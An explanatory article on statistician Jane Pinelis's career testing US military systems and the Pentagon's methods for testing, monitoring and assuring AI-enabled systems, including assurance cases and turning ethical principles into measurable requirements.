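# Jane Pinelis on Testing and Assuring Military AI

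## Jane Pinelis's career and the Pentagon offices she worked in

Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis is a statistician who has spent most of her career testing military systems for the US Department of Defense. She directed testing for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses AI to find objects in imagery and video. From January 2020 she ran testing at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, and in 2022 she became the Pentagon's first chief of AI assurance. Her latest confirmed post, as of July 2025, is chief AI engineer of a branch of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Her central claim is that rigorous testing gives a military an advantage in AI.

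In the abstract of a talk for the University of Michigan's *Statistics Department Distinguished Alumni Speaker Series*, Pinelis presented AI assurance as a way to "facilitate speedy and agile deployment" of reliable systems, although testing is more often thought to slow deployment. AI assurance means building an argument, backed by evidence, that people can trust an AI system for a stated use. She also acknowledged that the standards and processes for testing military AI remained "largely a research endeavor", so much of the benefit still depended on methods that had yet to be developed.

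### How the Pentagon tests equipment

Pinelis came to AI from the Pentagon's existing system of testing, which has two main parts. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building a system, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, the intended users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. A radio might transmit over the specified distance on a test range and still fail in the field because a soldier wearing gloves can't change the channel. Developmental tests come early enough that faults are cheap to fix, but they mostly cover conditions the engineers thought to specify. Operational tests can catch problems the specification missed, though by then the design is largely settled.

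A director under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, whose office issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), oversees developmental testing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is known as DOT&E, oversees operational testing. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the director as the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational testing and on live-fire testing, which examines how a system and its crew withstand real weapons. DOT&E is independent of the programmes whose systems it judges, so the official responsible for a programme's schedule does not also evaluate its test results. The armed services also have their own operational testing organisations, and Pinelis worked for one,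 the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity.

AI does not fit this arrangement well. The developmental testing office says on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools for assessing them are still emerging.

### The Marine Corps experiment

Pinelis earned a bachelor's degree in statistics, economics and mathematics, then a master's and a doctorate in statistics, all at the University of Michigan. *Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis*, a biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, lists her specialities as the design of experiments, causal inference and propensity score methods. A propensity score is the estimated chance that a person with given characteristics would end up in one group rather than another. Comparing people with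 similar scores reduces the bias that arises when groups are not assigned at random. Her other defence work covered wargaming, military recruiting, mental health and nuclear non-proliferation.

In her best-known early project, Pinelis led the design and analysis of a Marine Corps study of women in combat roles. The Commandant of the Marine Corps had ordered the creation of a mixed-gender unit, the Ground Combat Element Integrated Task Force. According to CNA (2015), a research organisation that studied the task force, the unit was meant to help develop physical standards that applied equally to men and women, and to show how integration affected readiness and mission success in units then closed to women.

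The work ran from October 2014 to July 2015. Marines first trained in their combat specialities, individually and in teams, and then performed set combat tasks in a simulated operating environment while testers measured their physical performance. Leaders (2015), in *Integrated Task Force infantry Marines kick off MCOTEA assessment*, followed the infantry through five months of training in North Carolina, with more than 20 live-fire exercises, and a week of trial runs in the California desert. This preparation mattered statistically because teams still learning their jobs would have improved during the experiment, and that improvement could have been mistaken for an effect of something else.

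The tasks involved equipment as well as physical effort. A photograph published by the U.S. Marine Corps (2015) shows the crew of a light armoured vehicle during the casualty evacuation part of the assessment, with the gunner and driver carrying a simulated casualty while the vehicle commander provides security. Such a crew's performance depends on its members, how they work together, the load, the ground, the heat and fatigue. To attribute a difference in performance to any one of these factors, an experimenter has to hold the others steady or vary them according to a plan.

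Before she tested any algorithm, Pinelis had run this large field experiment on a team of people using machines. An analyst working with an image-recognition model is a similar object of study, since the result depends on both the analyst and the model. Her biographies record no AI work in the experiment, however, and it would be a stretch to call it preparation for Maven. She later co-wrote a book about the experience, *The Experiment of a Lifetime*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "doing science in the wild".

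The information about her part in the study comes from her biographies. The official report, *Ground combat element integrated task force*, is catalogued under another author's name (Moore, 2015), and the public version contains redactions.

### Test science for DOT&E

After working in one service's testing organisation, Pinelis became test science lead at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon. Her work there supported the whole department. According to AIAA, she managed a team of scientists who helped DOT&E's director and chief scientist make statistical test design part of ordinary testing practice.

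Statistical design can reduce the number of flights a test needs. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that testers want to know how an aircraft sensor performs by day and by night, at high and low altitude, over desert and forest, against moving and still targets, and in clear and hazy air. Five conditions with two settings each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and every flight is expensive. Sixteen well-chosen flights are enough to estimate the effect of each condition and of each pair of conditions acting together, provided that effects requiring three or more conditions at once are negligible. Those sixteen flights provide no spare data for measuring random variation, so a careful tester would repeat some of them. Testers who use this method know which flights to make and have an explicit account of what the test assumed and left out.

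### Project Maven

The dates of her next move are somewhat unclear. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government appointments, reported that she spent nearly four years at the Applied Physics Laboratory before January 2020, as director of test and evaluation of algorithmic warfare. Maven's formal name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, so she seems to have run its testing from the Laboratory. But those four years would have begun in early 2016, before Maven existed, so she can't have spent all of them on it.

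Pinelis was the first director of testing at Maven, which belonged to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. According to AIAA, she directed developmental testing of computer vision, machine translation, facial recognition and natural language processing (software that handles human language), a wider range than the object detection for which the programme is known. Her team devised metrics for different levels of testing and used the results to recommend to Maven's leaders which models to field. She also oversaw operational testing and tests of how people worked with the models.

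Developmental testing of a model like these generally means running it on examples that its builders kept out of training and that people have already labeled with the right answers, then counting the errors. The important errors differ by type of model. An object detector can miss a vehicle or report one that isn't there, while a facial recognition system can match a face to the wrong person. Pinelis's biographies establish that she did this kind of work but give no metric, pass mark or error rate from Maven. They also don't say whether a recommendation from her team ever kept a model out of the field, which would be the best evidence of how much the testing influenced decisions.

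### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

The JAIC was a much broader operation than Maven. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the Pentagon created it in June 2018 under the department's chief information officer and made it responsible for coordinating AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Its early missions included disaster relief, service members' health, business processes and predicting when equipment would need maintenance. Pinelis joined in January 2020 as its first chief of test and evaluation. She had tested one programme's models at Maven, but at the JAIC she also had to develop testing products and standards that other parts of the department could use.

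The job gave her a modest public profile. Photographs from DVIDS (2020), the military's media service, show her taking questions in the Pentagon briefing room on 10 September 2020 beside the centre's head, Nand Mulchandani, and its chief of joint warfighting operations, Colonel Brad Boyd. On 29 October 2021 she gave an online lecture to systems engineers, *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*. That December she announced she was leaving the testing post.

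### One chief for testing and ethics

She was back within weeks, in a different job. On 7 January 2022, Barnett (2022) reported in DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for 'AI assurance'* that Pinelis would become the centre's chief of AI assurance, working part-time while also serving as chief AI engineer at the Applied Physics Laboratory. The two jobs overlapped from the start, though later biographies tend to list the Pentagon post as "prior" to the Laboratory one.

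The new post combined test and evaluation with Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for putting its five AI ethical principles into practice. Each had previously had its own chief. Sarah Flaherty, a JAIC spokeswoman, told reporters that one aim of the merger was to make the principles operational through a robust assurance process. This meant that teams would have to show evidence that they were following the principles.

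Pinelis emphasized that a soldier deciding whether to rely on a system needs different evidence from an official deciding whether to buy it, and that an allied government needs something different again. Assurance could draw on mathematical proof and reasoned argument as well as test scores. This widened her job considerably. Besides reporting what a system did, as a chief of testing does, a chief of assurance must judge which claims the results support, and for whom. The office's stated goal of "justified confidence" grew out of this second task.

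On paper, Pinelis reported directly to the JAIC's director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, and supervised a head of testing and a head of Responsible AI. In January 2022 neither post had a permanent holder. Alka Patel had left the Responsible AI post the previous October, and Sunmin Kim, the centre's policy lead, was filling in. The testing post stayed open until May, when Elliott arrived from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, as Hoffman (2022) reported in *Jonathan Elliott Appointed JAIC Chief of Test & Evaluation*. The combined structure therefore spent its first few months with a part-time chief and no permanent head of either testing or Responsible AI. This limits how much the office could be expected to have achieved in early 2022, but it isn't evidence against the idea of combining them.

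### From the JAIC to the CDAO

On 8 December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to succeed the JAIC, where Pinelis worked. In testimony to Congress, the Department of Defense (2023) described the CDAO as combining the authorities and resources of four organisations: the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service and the Advancing Analytics office. It was responsible for policy on data, analytics and AI across the department, and for the digital infrastructure to support them.

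Accounts differ on how much this raised AI's standing within the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a promotion, from reporting to the chief information officer to reporting to the deputy secretary. But DefenseScoop wrote in January 2022 that the JAIC already reported to the deputy secretary. If so, the change placed the JAIC within a larger organisation and ended its direct reporting to the deputy secretary.

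After the merger, assurance continued as a directorate headed by Pinelis. The CDAO reached full operating capability on 1 June 2022. According to GovernmentCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support*, she told a Pentagon symposium that month that her staff would supply arguments and evidence that AI systems met users' requirements and performed adequately in operational conditions. She said no system would ever be perfect, but each one had to be "an asset and not a liability" to the people who received it.

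Elliott later directed assurance and assessment at the CDAO. He now runs a unit that leads the department's adoption of the most advanced commercial AI, according to the CDAO's *Jonathan Elliott*. The CDAO moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, well after Pinelis left.

### Departure and work at the Laboratory

Pinelis most likely left the CDAO between February and June 2023, but the date is uncertain because the evidence consists mainly of speaker biographies. The February 2023 conference programme of AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, still lists her as the CDAO's chief of AI assurance. On 28 June 2023 the podcast TechSequences' *Building Trust in AI Systems* (2023) introduced her only as chief AI engineer at the Laboratory. This is weak evidence that she had left, since she had held both jobs at once and the hosts may have mentioned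 only one. In an episode of ChinaTalk (2023) released on 1 August, the host, Schneider, introduced her as "previously" at the JAIC, but he was referring to her old testing job, which she had given up by January 2022. A Canadian biography, the CDA Institute's *Jane Pinelis*, describes the assurance post as a past job but is undated.

At the Laboratory she works in the Applied Information Sciences Branch, where she leads a group of scientists and analysts who develop AI systems, assure them and integrate them into use. According to her biography at CSIS, a Washington think tank, she also helps create assurance products and standards for testing AI across the Defense Department. She therefore still works on how the Pentagon should test AI, but she now does so from an outside laboratory that cannot require anyone in the department to follow its advice. *Yevgeniya Pinelis*, an entry in the online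 directory The Org, also gives her the title of chief scientist for special operations, which no other biography confirms.

The latest dated confirmation of her post comes from a panel on 15 July 2025 at AFCEA's *TechNet Emergence*, a military technology conference. AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E* reported that she argued there for the government to enforce a set of testing policies for AI. She said developers should evaluate models early, so they can fix mistakes before building on them, and then test often and repeatably. She also asked for supporting infrastructure to store test data and run "live, virtual and constructive" simulations, the military's terms for real people using real equipment, real people in simulators, and simulated people operating simulated equipment.

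## How her office tested AI, from the model to the fielded system

In her October 2021 lecture to systems engineers, Jane Pinelis explained why AI is hard to test. She said military tasks are changeable and "poorly constrained", so success is hard to define or measure, while failures can be catastrophic. Testers can try only a fraction of the conditions a system will meet, and she called extending their results to other conditions "difficult to impossible". In the talk's abstract, she wrote that government testing has similar objectives for AI and traditional systems, but that the science, practice, skills and infrastructure needed an update.

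### Why a good score can mislead

An invented example shows why it is hard to extend test results to new conditions. Suppose an object detector is right on 95% of desert images and 60% of snow images. A test set of 180 desert images and 20 snow images yields 171 + 12 = 183 correct answers out of 200, a score of 91.5%. If the unit that receives the detector splits its time evenly between desert and snow, the detector's accuracy will be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The gap comes from the different mix of conditions in the deployment, not from a mistake in the test.

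Reporting the two scores separately helps because a commander can then reweight them for a particular location. But the detector was correct on only twelve of twenty answers in snow, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%, so its performance there is still very uncertain. Reweighting also can't account for conditions missing from the test set, such as heavy smoke.

Even a perfect test record leaves the failure rate uncertain. A system that fails once in a hundred tries still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 clean trials rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. Testers need roughly 3,000 clean trials to lower that bound to 0.1%. Both bounds apply only to the conditions sampled and assume independent trials, and 300 consecutive video frames of one parked truck are closer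 to a single trial.

Pinelis had raised the data problem that June at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*, she linked AI's new failure modes to its dependence on training data, and so to whether those data are good and representative. She recommended design of experiments, a method for planning which conditions to test, which she had promoted at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

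That leaves the question of when to stop testing. How much testing is enough was a central question of *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the Air Force by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee answered that it depends on context, including how urgent the need is, what could go wrong and how predictable the system has to be. It gave users as much say as developers and testers, and expected users to compare an AI system with whatever they had before. This seems right, though it doesn't give testers a number to plan with.

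### Testing the model alone

Pinelis's office divided the work into stages. In May 2020 the JAIC said her team worked with the centre's projects to carry out algorithm, system and operational testing on every AI product. By the June 2021 workshop, according to NIST's record, she was describing four "pillars", which now included the fit between people and system.

At the first stage, as at Maven, testers count a model's errors on data it wasn't trained on. The JAIC's logistics project got the office's first test harness, software that automatically runs the same tests on different models. The harness scored vendors' models on representative data and helped the team recommend which ones to field.

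In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a CDAO presentation, Elliott (2022) listed several things to measure besides accuracy, including how fast the model processes data, how it performs on altered inputs and whether its confidence is well calibrated. A calibrated detector that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. Calibration matters later on, because a user or other software may rely on the reported confidence to decide when to step in. Elliott also listed checks on the labels, which are the answers treated as correct. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will score 95%, and a model that has learned the labelers' mistakes may score higher.

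The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists lessons from supporting AI programmes. It warns testers that they will "almost certainly" divide training data from test data wrongly the first time, and advises them to keep some data in reserve. If images from one flight end up in both sets, the model can score well by recognising the scene. And each time developers use a test set to choose between versions, they fit the model to that set a little more, so the score loses value as independent evidence. The CDAO also told testers that the metrics they start with will not be the right ones.

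This stage also covers deliberate deception. Ordinary robustness tests add the blur, noise or haze that a sensor might meet by chance. In an adversarial test, the tester searches for the change that does the most damage, such as a pattern of pixels that makes a detector miss a vehicle. At the NIST workshop, Bill Scherlis of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said that attackers can spoof AI models and that modern machine learning was unlikely to become trustworthy enough for autonomous missions. In 2021 Pinelis still classed adversarial testing as research, with DARPA and MITRE doing the work. By August 2022 Elliott could show a working platform, Armory, which came out of a DARPA programme. It measures how well models withstand known attacks on images, video and audio, so a model that passes could still fail against a new attack.

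The larger weakness of model testing is how much it leaves out. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that industry's tools for defence testing checked a model's accuracy in isolation and were "very biased toward computer vision". The CDAO said in 2024 that its own shared tools dealt entirely with model testing, beginning with image classification and object detection. It started there because the same model test can serve many missions, while later stages require knowledge of each one. As a result, testers were best equipped for model testing, the stage furthest from use in the field.

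The CDAO tried to narrow that gap with written guidance. In May 2024, after Pinelis had left, the CDAO (2024) announced frameworks for testing models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing, which match the four pillars she had described three years earlier. Under the model framework, testers should evaluate and document the data as well as the model, and choose performance measures that suit the mission. For a detector on a small drone, speed on a weak processor might matter as much as accuracy. The CDAO wrote the guidance for testers with no background in AI and hoped to get them to "an ~80-90% solution". That modest aim was probably sensible, given how few specialists the department had.

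### Putting the model into a system

At the second stage the model goes into the equipment that will carry it, along with the sensors, software and communication links. Pinelis named five things to test:

- Functionality is the system's ability to do the work it is for.
- Reliability is the probability that it performs correctly for a stated length of time.
- Interoperability is its ability to connect and communicate with other systems, including those from other manufacturers.
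- Compatibility means that two or more applications can run in the same environment.
- Security testing looks for vulnerabilities.

An accurate model can fail any of these. A detector might find a vehicle correctly but send its position to a map that expects coordinates in another format, or it might run so slowly on the aircraft's onboard processor that the vehicle has moved by the time the result arrives.

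Reliability needs different statistics from accuracy because it concerns how long a system works before it fails. NIST recorded Pinelis recommending survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. These methods can use data from tests that end before the system fails. If a system is still working when a test ends after 50 hours, the analyst knows only that it lasted more than 50 hours, but can combine that with the trials that ended in failure.

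Integration tests can miss problems between systems that each work properly. The National Academies warned of cascading effects when several AI systems interact across weapons, command networks and cyber networks. Integration tests also show little about whether operators will use the output well.

### Testing people and machines together

For the third stage, Pinelis's office organised its tests around a cycle American officers commonly use to describe decisions in combat: observe, orient, decide, act. Pinelis described each part as something the user needs.

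Observing and orienting come first, and she treated them together. The user needs to "understand and predict the situation", so testers can measure whether the information the user receives is accurate, timely, relevant and interpretable. They can also compare what users believe is happening with what is happening, for example by pausing a simulation and asking users where the enemy vehicles are.

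To decide well, the user has to judge where and how to use the system. The framework lists two failures: over-trust, which leads to misuse, and under-trust, which leads to disuse. Calibrated trust lies between them and means that the user relies on the system as much as its reliability in that situation justifies.

Testers can count both failures. Suppose two analysts each review 100 detections in snow, of which 60 are correct. The first learned to use the system in the desert, where it was nearly always right. She accepts all 60 correct detections and 30 of the 40 false ones. The second saw the system make some embarrassing mistakes early on. He rejects all 40 false detections but also 30 of the correct ones. Each makes 70 correct decisions out of 100, so a test that reports only the team's overall accuracy would not show that she accepted 75% of the false detections and he rejected half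 of the correct ones. She needs to learn where the system is weak, and he needs evidence of where it is strong. The slides name the two failures but give no formula or acceptable level for either. The acceptable level would surely differ between a logistics forecast and a target.

To act, the user must be able to get the system to do what they need and intend. Tests of this cover ease of use and whether a person can take back control in time. The framework also covers "off-label" use, in which people use a system for something its designers never planned. It lists low workload as a concern alongside high workload, because someone with little to do may stop paying attention.

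A short trial will probably understate some of these problems, because people know that testers are watching them and complacency may develop only after the system has performed well for months. The CDAO nonetheless gave this stage more weight in 2024, when it wrote that generative AI had made it "even more vital" to evaluate the person and the AI as a unit.

According to the National Academies, the need for such tests depends on how people and the AI work together. An AI element, such as a route planner, has little contact with users, and engineers can mostly test it by itself. People use an independent system, such as Project Maven, through a fixed interface. In a "joint cognitive system", such as a pilot and an aircraft with several AI components, the human and the machine pass tasks back and forth, and neither can do the job alone. The committee considered this the hardest case, because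 small mismatches between human and machine abilities are difficult to anticipate or simulate.

### Operational testing in small steps

Large programmes traditionally leave operational testing until a late, formal event called initial operational test and evaluation. Pinelis proposed preceding it with "tactical testing", a series of smaller, more frequent tests in different environments and against different threats, each stressing one aspect of the mission. A team might try a drone's detector at night one month and jam its data link the next. Developers would then find weaknesses while they were still cheap to fix.

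But the system may change between tests. If engineers retrain the model after the third test, the first three sets of results describe the old model. Testers then have to repeat some of the earlier work or justify carrying the results forward. Small tests are therefore better for finding faults than for accumulating proof, unless somebody carefully tracks which version produced which result.

When the version does stay fixed, sequential test design can save effort. Pinelis listed it as a research topic for several organisations, including DOT&E and the Applied Physics Laboratory. The tester checks the evidence after each trial and stops when it is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of trials in advance. Suppose a success rate of 90% is acceptable, 70% is not, and the tester will tolerate about a 5% risk of error either way. A fixed test needs about 40 trials. Under the standard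 sequential rule, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% rate by 0.9/0.7, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.3. The test ends when the running product passes 19 or falls below 1/19, so twelve straight successes are enough to accept the system and three straight failures to reject it. The tester has to set the rule beforehand, because someone who keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result will approve too many bad systems.

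Pinelis also wanted operational tests to treat decisions as part of performance. She distinguished perceptual decisions about what something is, procedural decisions about how to do a task, and executive decisions that set goals. She noted that the type of decision affects how to test but did not explain how. Scoring probably differs. Testers can check a drone's identification of a truck against a known answer, but the drone may have several acceptable routes to the truck, and whether it should have pursued the truck at all depends on what the commander wanted.

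Since no programme can test everything, Pinelis argued that some failures will be unexpected and need to be "graceful". On unfamiliar terrain, a detector that fails gracefully might lower its confidence and hand the decision to a person, while a brittle one would report a false target with full confidence. She presented graceful failure partly as a way to keep the tests themselves safe. It also reduces the harm from failures the tests miss. The safeguard fails if the model doesn't detect that the terrain is unfamiliar, so testers need to provoke failures on purpose and see what happens.

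The National Academies criticised the existing testing process more strongly than Pinelis did. Her small tests still led up to the traditional formal test, whereas the National Academies committee concluded that processes with a clear line between developmental and operational testing "fail" when testers apply them to AI. A DOT&E official told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be". He said that DOT&E's established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it did not yet have equivalents. The committee advised the Air Force to consider using the CDAO's frameworks in the meantime. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) later set out formal procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, more than a year after Pinelis had left.

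### After fielding

Pinelis argued in 2021 for testing across the "cradle-to-grave system lifecycle", but in August 2022 Elliott still described testing after deployment as "a new addition" to the CDAO's assurance portfolio. Elliott gave three reasons for it: data drift, continuous software updates, and adversaries who adapt to a system's weaknesses.

Data drift is a change over time in the data a fielded system receives. If the detector in the first example went into service where 10% of images showed snow, and winter raised that share to 50%, its accuracy would fall from 91.5% to 77.5% even though its code hadn't changed.

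The fall is harder to notice than to calculate, because images in the field aren't labelled with the right answers. Operators can watch for indirect signs, such as a shift in the kind of images coming in. The National Academies described how some self-driving car makers selectively record moments when the driver and the AI disagree, which gives them a manageable set of cases to examine. The committee wanted military platforms to record their sensor data and the model's behaviour in a form that engineers could use for retraining. It also pointed out that commercial monitoring tools are often built for a fast, constant connection, which a unit at the front may not have. Such a unit might need people who can retrain and retest a model on the spot.

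The committee also gave the clearest advice on when to retest. It agreed with DOT&E that when a system performs mission-critical or safety-critical tasks, especially ones that can have lethal effects, a substantive update should get a "mini" operational test before it reaches users. Testers could do this quickly in a realistic simulation. The amount of testing would depend on the scope of the change, and the committee expected later versions to need less in most cases, based partly on the experience of Maven and the JAIC.

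However, the scope of a change to a neural network is hard to judge. Retraining a model with even a few thousand added snow images can alter its behaviour everywhere, including in the desert. The committee therefore wanted testers to check a retrained model under both the old and new conditions.

Drift and enemy adaptation are more awkward triggers than updates because no engineer decides when they happen. In 2022 the CDAO was still asking how to instrument fielded systems and which interventions suited which circumstances. On an undated resource page, it asks programmes whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability, but lets them choose the indicators. A programme that sets its limit before fielding at least makes that choice before anyone depends on the system. The limit could be, for example, a fall of five percentage points in accuracy on a monthly sample that analysts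 label by hand.

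## How test results and ethical principles become grounds for trust

A test score isn't enough to decide whether anyone should use a system. The detector that scored 91.5% on mostly desert images might suit a desert unit but not one in the mountains. Pinelis's office therefore treated test results as one part of an argument about a particular use. Its formula was that arguments plus evidence produce justified confidence, or confidence based on reasons other people can examine.

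### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a short information sheet issued under Pinelis, the CDAO told programmes to build such cases from several methods and sources of evidence, but it gave no template. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), published after she had left, sets out a process for the CDAO and is the fullest public account. Its co-authors include Elliott, who had run testing under Pinelis, and someone who worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory. Pinelis was not an author, so the paper is evidence of how the office's approach developed rather than of her own views.

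Under the 2025 process, the main claim is always that the system, within a defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use. Developers split this claim into sub-claims and decide what evidence each one needs. They then test the system, fix the problems they find and submit the case for review, repeating the cycle until the people with a stake in the system accept the main claim.

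As an illustration, suppose a unit wants an object detector to help its analysts find vehicles in drone video. A small assurance case, with invented figures, might look like this:

- **Claim:** In daylight and clear weather over desert, the detector helps analysts find vehicles without adding unacceptable risk.
- **Sub-claim 1:** The detector finds at least 90% of vehicles. Evidence: it found 376 of 400 in images kept out of training. That is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 96%.
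- **Sub-claim 2:** Analysts reject most false detections. Evidence: they rejected 46 of 50 in a field exercise.
- **Sub-claim 3:** Analysts stop relying on the detector when conditions change. Evidence: in a simulated dust storm, 11 of 12 switched to searching by eye within a minute.
- **Limits:** Nobody tested the detector at night, in snow or against camouflage, and the results apply only to the current version of the model.

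The figures support the claim only if the 400 test vehicles resemble the ones the unit will meet, and someone has to argue that they do. If all 400 came from two American training ranges, a reviewer could accept every number and still reject the first sub-claim. Writing the argument down gives the reviewer something specific to challenge, which a table of scores does not.

Doubt also adds up across the sub-claims. If all three must hold and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer may be only 85% sure of the whole (1 − 3 × 0.05, the worst case). This calculation doesn't account for missing sub-claims, such as one about enemy jamming.

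Safety engineers developed assurance cases for systems such as aircraft controls, which they could understand almost completely, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that such models often behave as "black boxes", typically with no formal theory to guarantee what they will do. They therefore hold that assurance lasts only while the system stays within its scope and its risks remain acceptable, and that developers must reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. That seems the right response, but it makes an assurance case for AI weaker and more temporary than one for a flight control system.

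### Proofs and arguments beside test scores

DefenseScoop reported that Pinelis wanted to count "formal mathematical reasoning" and "qualitative logical arguments" alongside test metrics, but she gave no examples of either. A proof might concern the ordinary software around a model. For example, it could establish that a drone's navigation code will never steer the drone across a set boundary, whatever the detector's output. Such a proof covers inputs that testers never tried, but it still assumes that the drone's location data is correct.

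Testers can also use mathematics to assess the model itself. At an Army-sponsored workshop in September 2022, summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained a method called conformal prediction. The tester takes labelled images that the model has not seen, scores how badly each correct label fits the model's output, and finds the threshold that 95% of these scores fall below. For a new image, the system reports every label that scores below the threshold, perhaps "truck or bus" instead of "truck". On average, the reported set will contain the right label 95% of the time.

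Roth pointed out that the guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that a detector can meet it on average while failing completely on a small group. If ambulances made up 3% of the vehicles, a detector could meet the 95% guarantee and still get every ambulance wrong.

A qualitative argument might be that a detector's mistakes can't directly hurt anyone, because an analyst checks each detection before anyone acts on it. This argument depends on careful checking, so an analyst who over-trusts the system would weaken it.

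An argument about a system's design can substantially change what people should conclude from its tests. Suppose a system either never fails or fails in 1% of trials on average, and it completes 300 independent trials without failing. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the system was the faulty kind should now put that chance at about 5%. Someone whose estimate a design argument had already lowered to 10% should now put it at about 0.5%, roughly a ninth of the first person's estimate. That extra confidence has no basis if the design argument was mistaken.

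### Tailoring the argument without misleading anyone

Pinelis wanted different evidence for soldiers, acquisition officials and allies but did not say how it should differ. Some differences are fairly obvious. A soldier needs to know when the detector tends to fail and what to do when it does. An official has to compare the detector with other products and check that the vendor's results can be repeated. An ally may have to satisfy its own laws without seeing classified test data.

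A programme eager to field its system could turn assurance into persuasion by picking the most flattering evidence for each audience. For example, it could tell soldiers about the system's score in desert tests and officials about its price, but tell no one how it performs in snow.

Under the 2025 framework's definitions, a system is "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. A stakeholder whom the developers had merely persuaded would count as much as one who understood the evidence. Developers also set the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, and the framework doesn't prescribe who should review the case. But Kapusta and colleagues define assurance itself as *grounds* for confidence. They also want stakeholders to be able to see which data and analyses support each claim, and they have developers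 write the rules for review during preparation, before most of the testing.

The best safeguard is probably to keep a single underlying case. Each audience could receive a different summary, but every summary would state the same limits and cite the same evidence. A reviewer who doesn't answer to the programme would also help, which is the role DOT&E has in operational testing.

Testers should be able to check whether an argument informs people or only persuades them. At the 2022 workshop, Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology described a study of people working with an automated adviser. As people learned more about the picture of the world behind its suggestions, they trusted its abilities less, but they performed better and were better at spotting its mistakes. Testers could give an assurance case to half of the soldiers in a group, then ask all of them to predict where the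 system will fail. If those who read the case are keener than the rest to use the system but no better at predicting its failures, it has persuaded them without informing them.

Pinelis does not appear to have answered this objection publicly. But her office classified over-trust as a failure, which implies that a good argument should sometimes reduce trust.

### Turning ethical principles into requirements

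Some claims in an assurance case are ethical. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The checks in the last column below are illustrations, not official tests.

| Principle | What it asks | What a tester might check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they build and use | Whether a named person approved each use |
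| Equitable | Developers take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Differences in error rates between groups or regions |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and auditors can examine its data, design and methods | Whether an outsider can trace an output to a model version and its data |
| Reliable | The system has well-defined uses and is safe, secure and effective in them | Error and failure rates under stated conditions |
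| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or switch off the system | How often, and how quickly, a shutdown works |

Six months after the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI, Pinelis told a government technology conference that ethical requirements were by nature very qualitative, according to Nextgov's *JAIC to expand ethics team*. She said testers had to translate them into something "very objective, very quantifiable for each product". She used the name "devsecethops" for a development loop in which a team collects user, security and ethical requirements at the start and feeds them back to the developers. She also predicted that the Pentagon would not move to more ambitious uses of AI until it had worked out how to quantify and test adherence to the principles.

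The governable principle shows how an ethical principle could become a test requirement. A hypothetical drone might be designed to follow a vehicle chosen by its operator, and one unintended behaviour would be switching to the wrong vehicle. A tester could require the drone to stop following within two seconds of the operator's command in at least 99% of attempts, including attempts over a weak data link. About 300 successes in a row would support that 99% rate at 95% confidence. A second requirement would cover the operator, who has to notice the switch before stopping the drone. Testers could swap vehicles in a simulator and time how long operators take to react.

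Setting a numerical limit for a principle such as "governable" still requires ethical judgement. A two-second delay may be fine for an unarmed drone and far too long for an armed one, and testing can't derive the right limit from the word itself. Someone with authority over the mission has to choose the limit and defend it.

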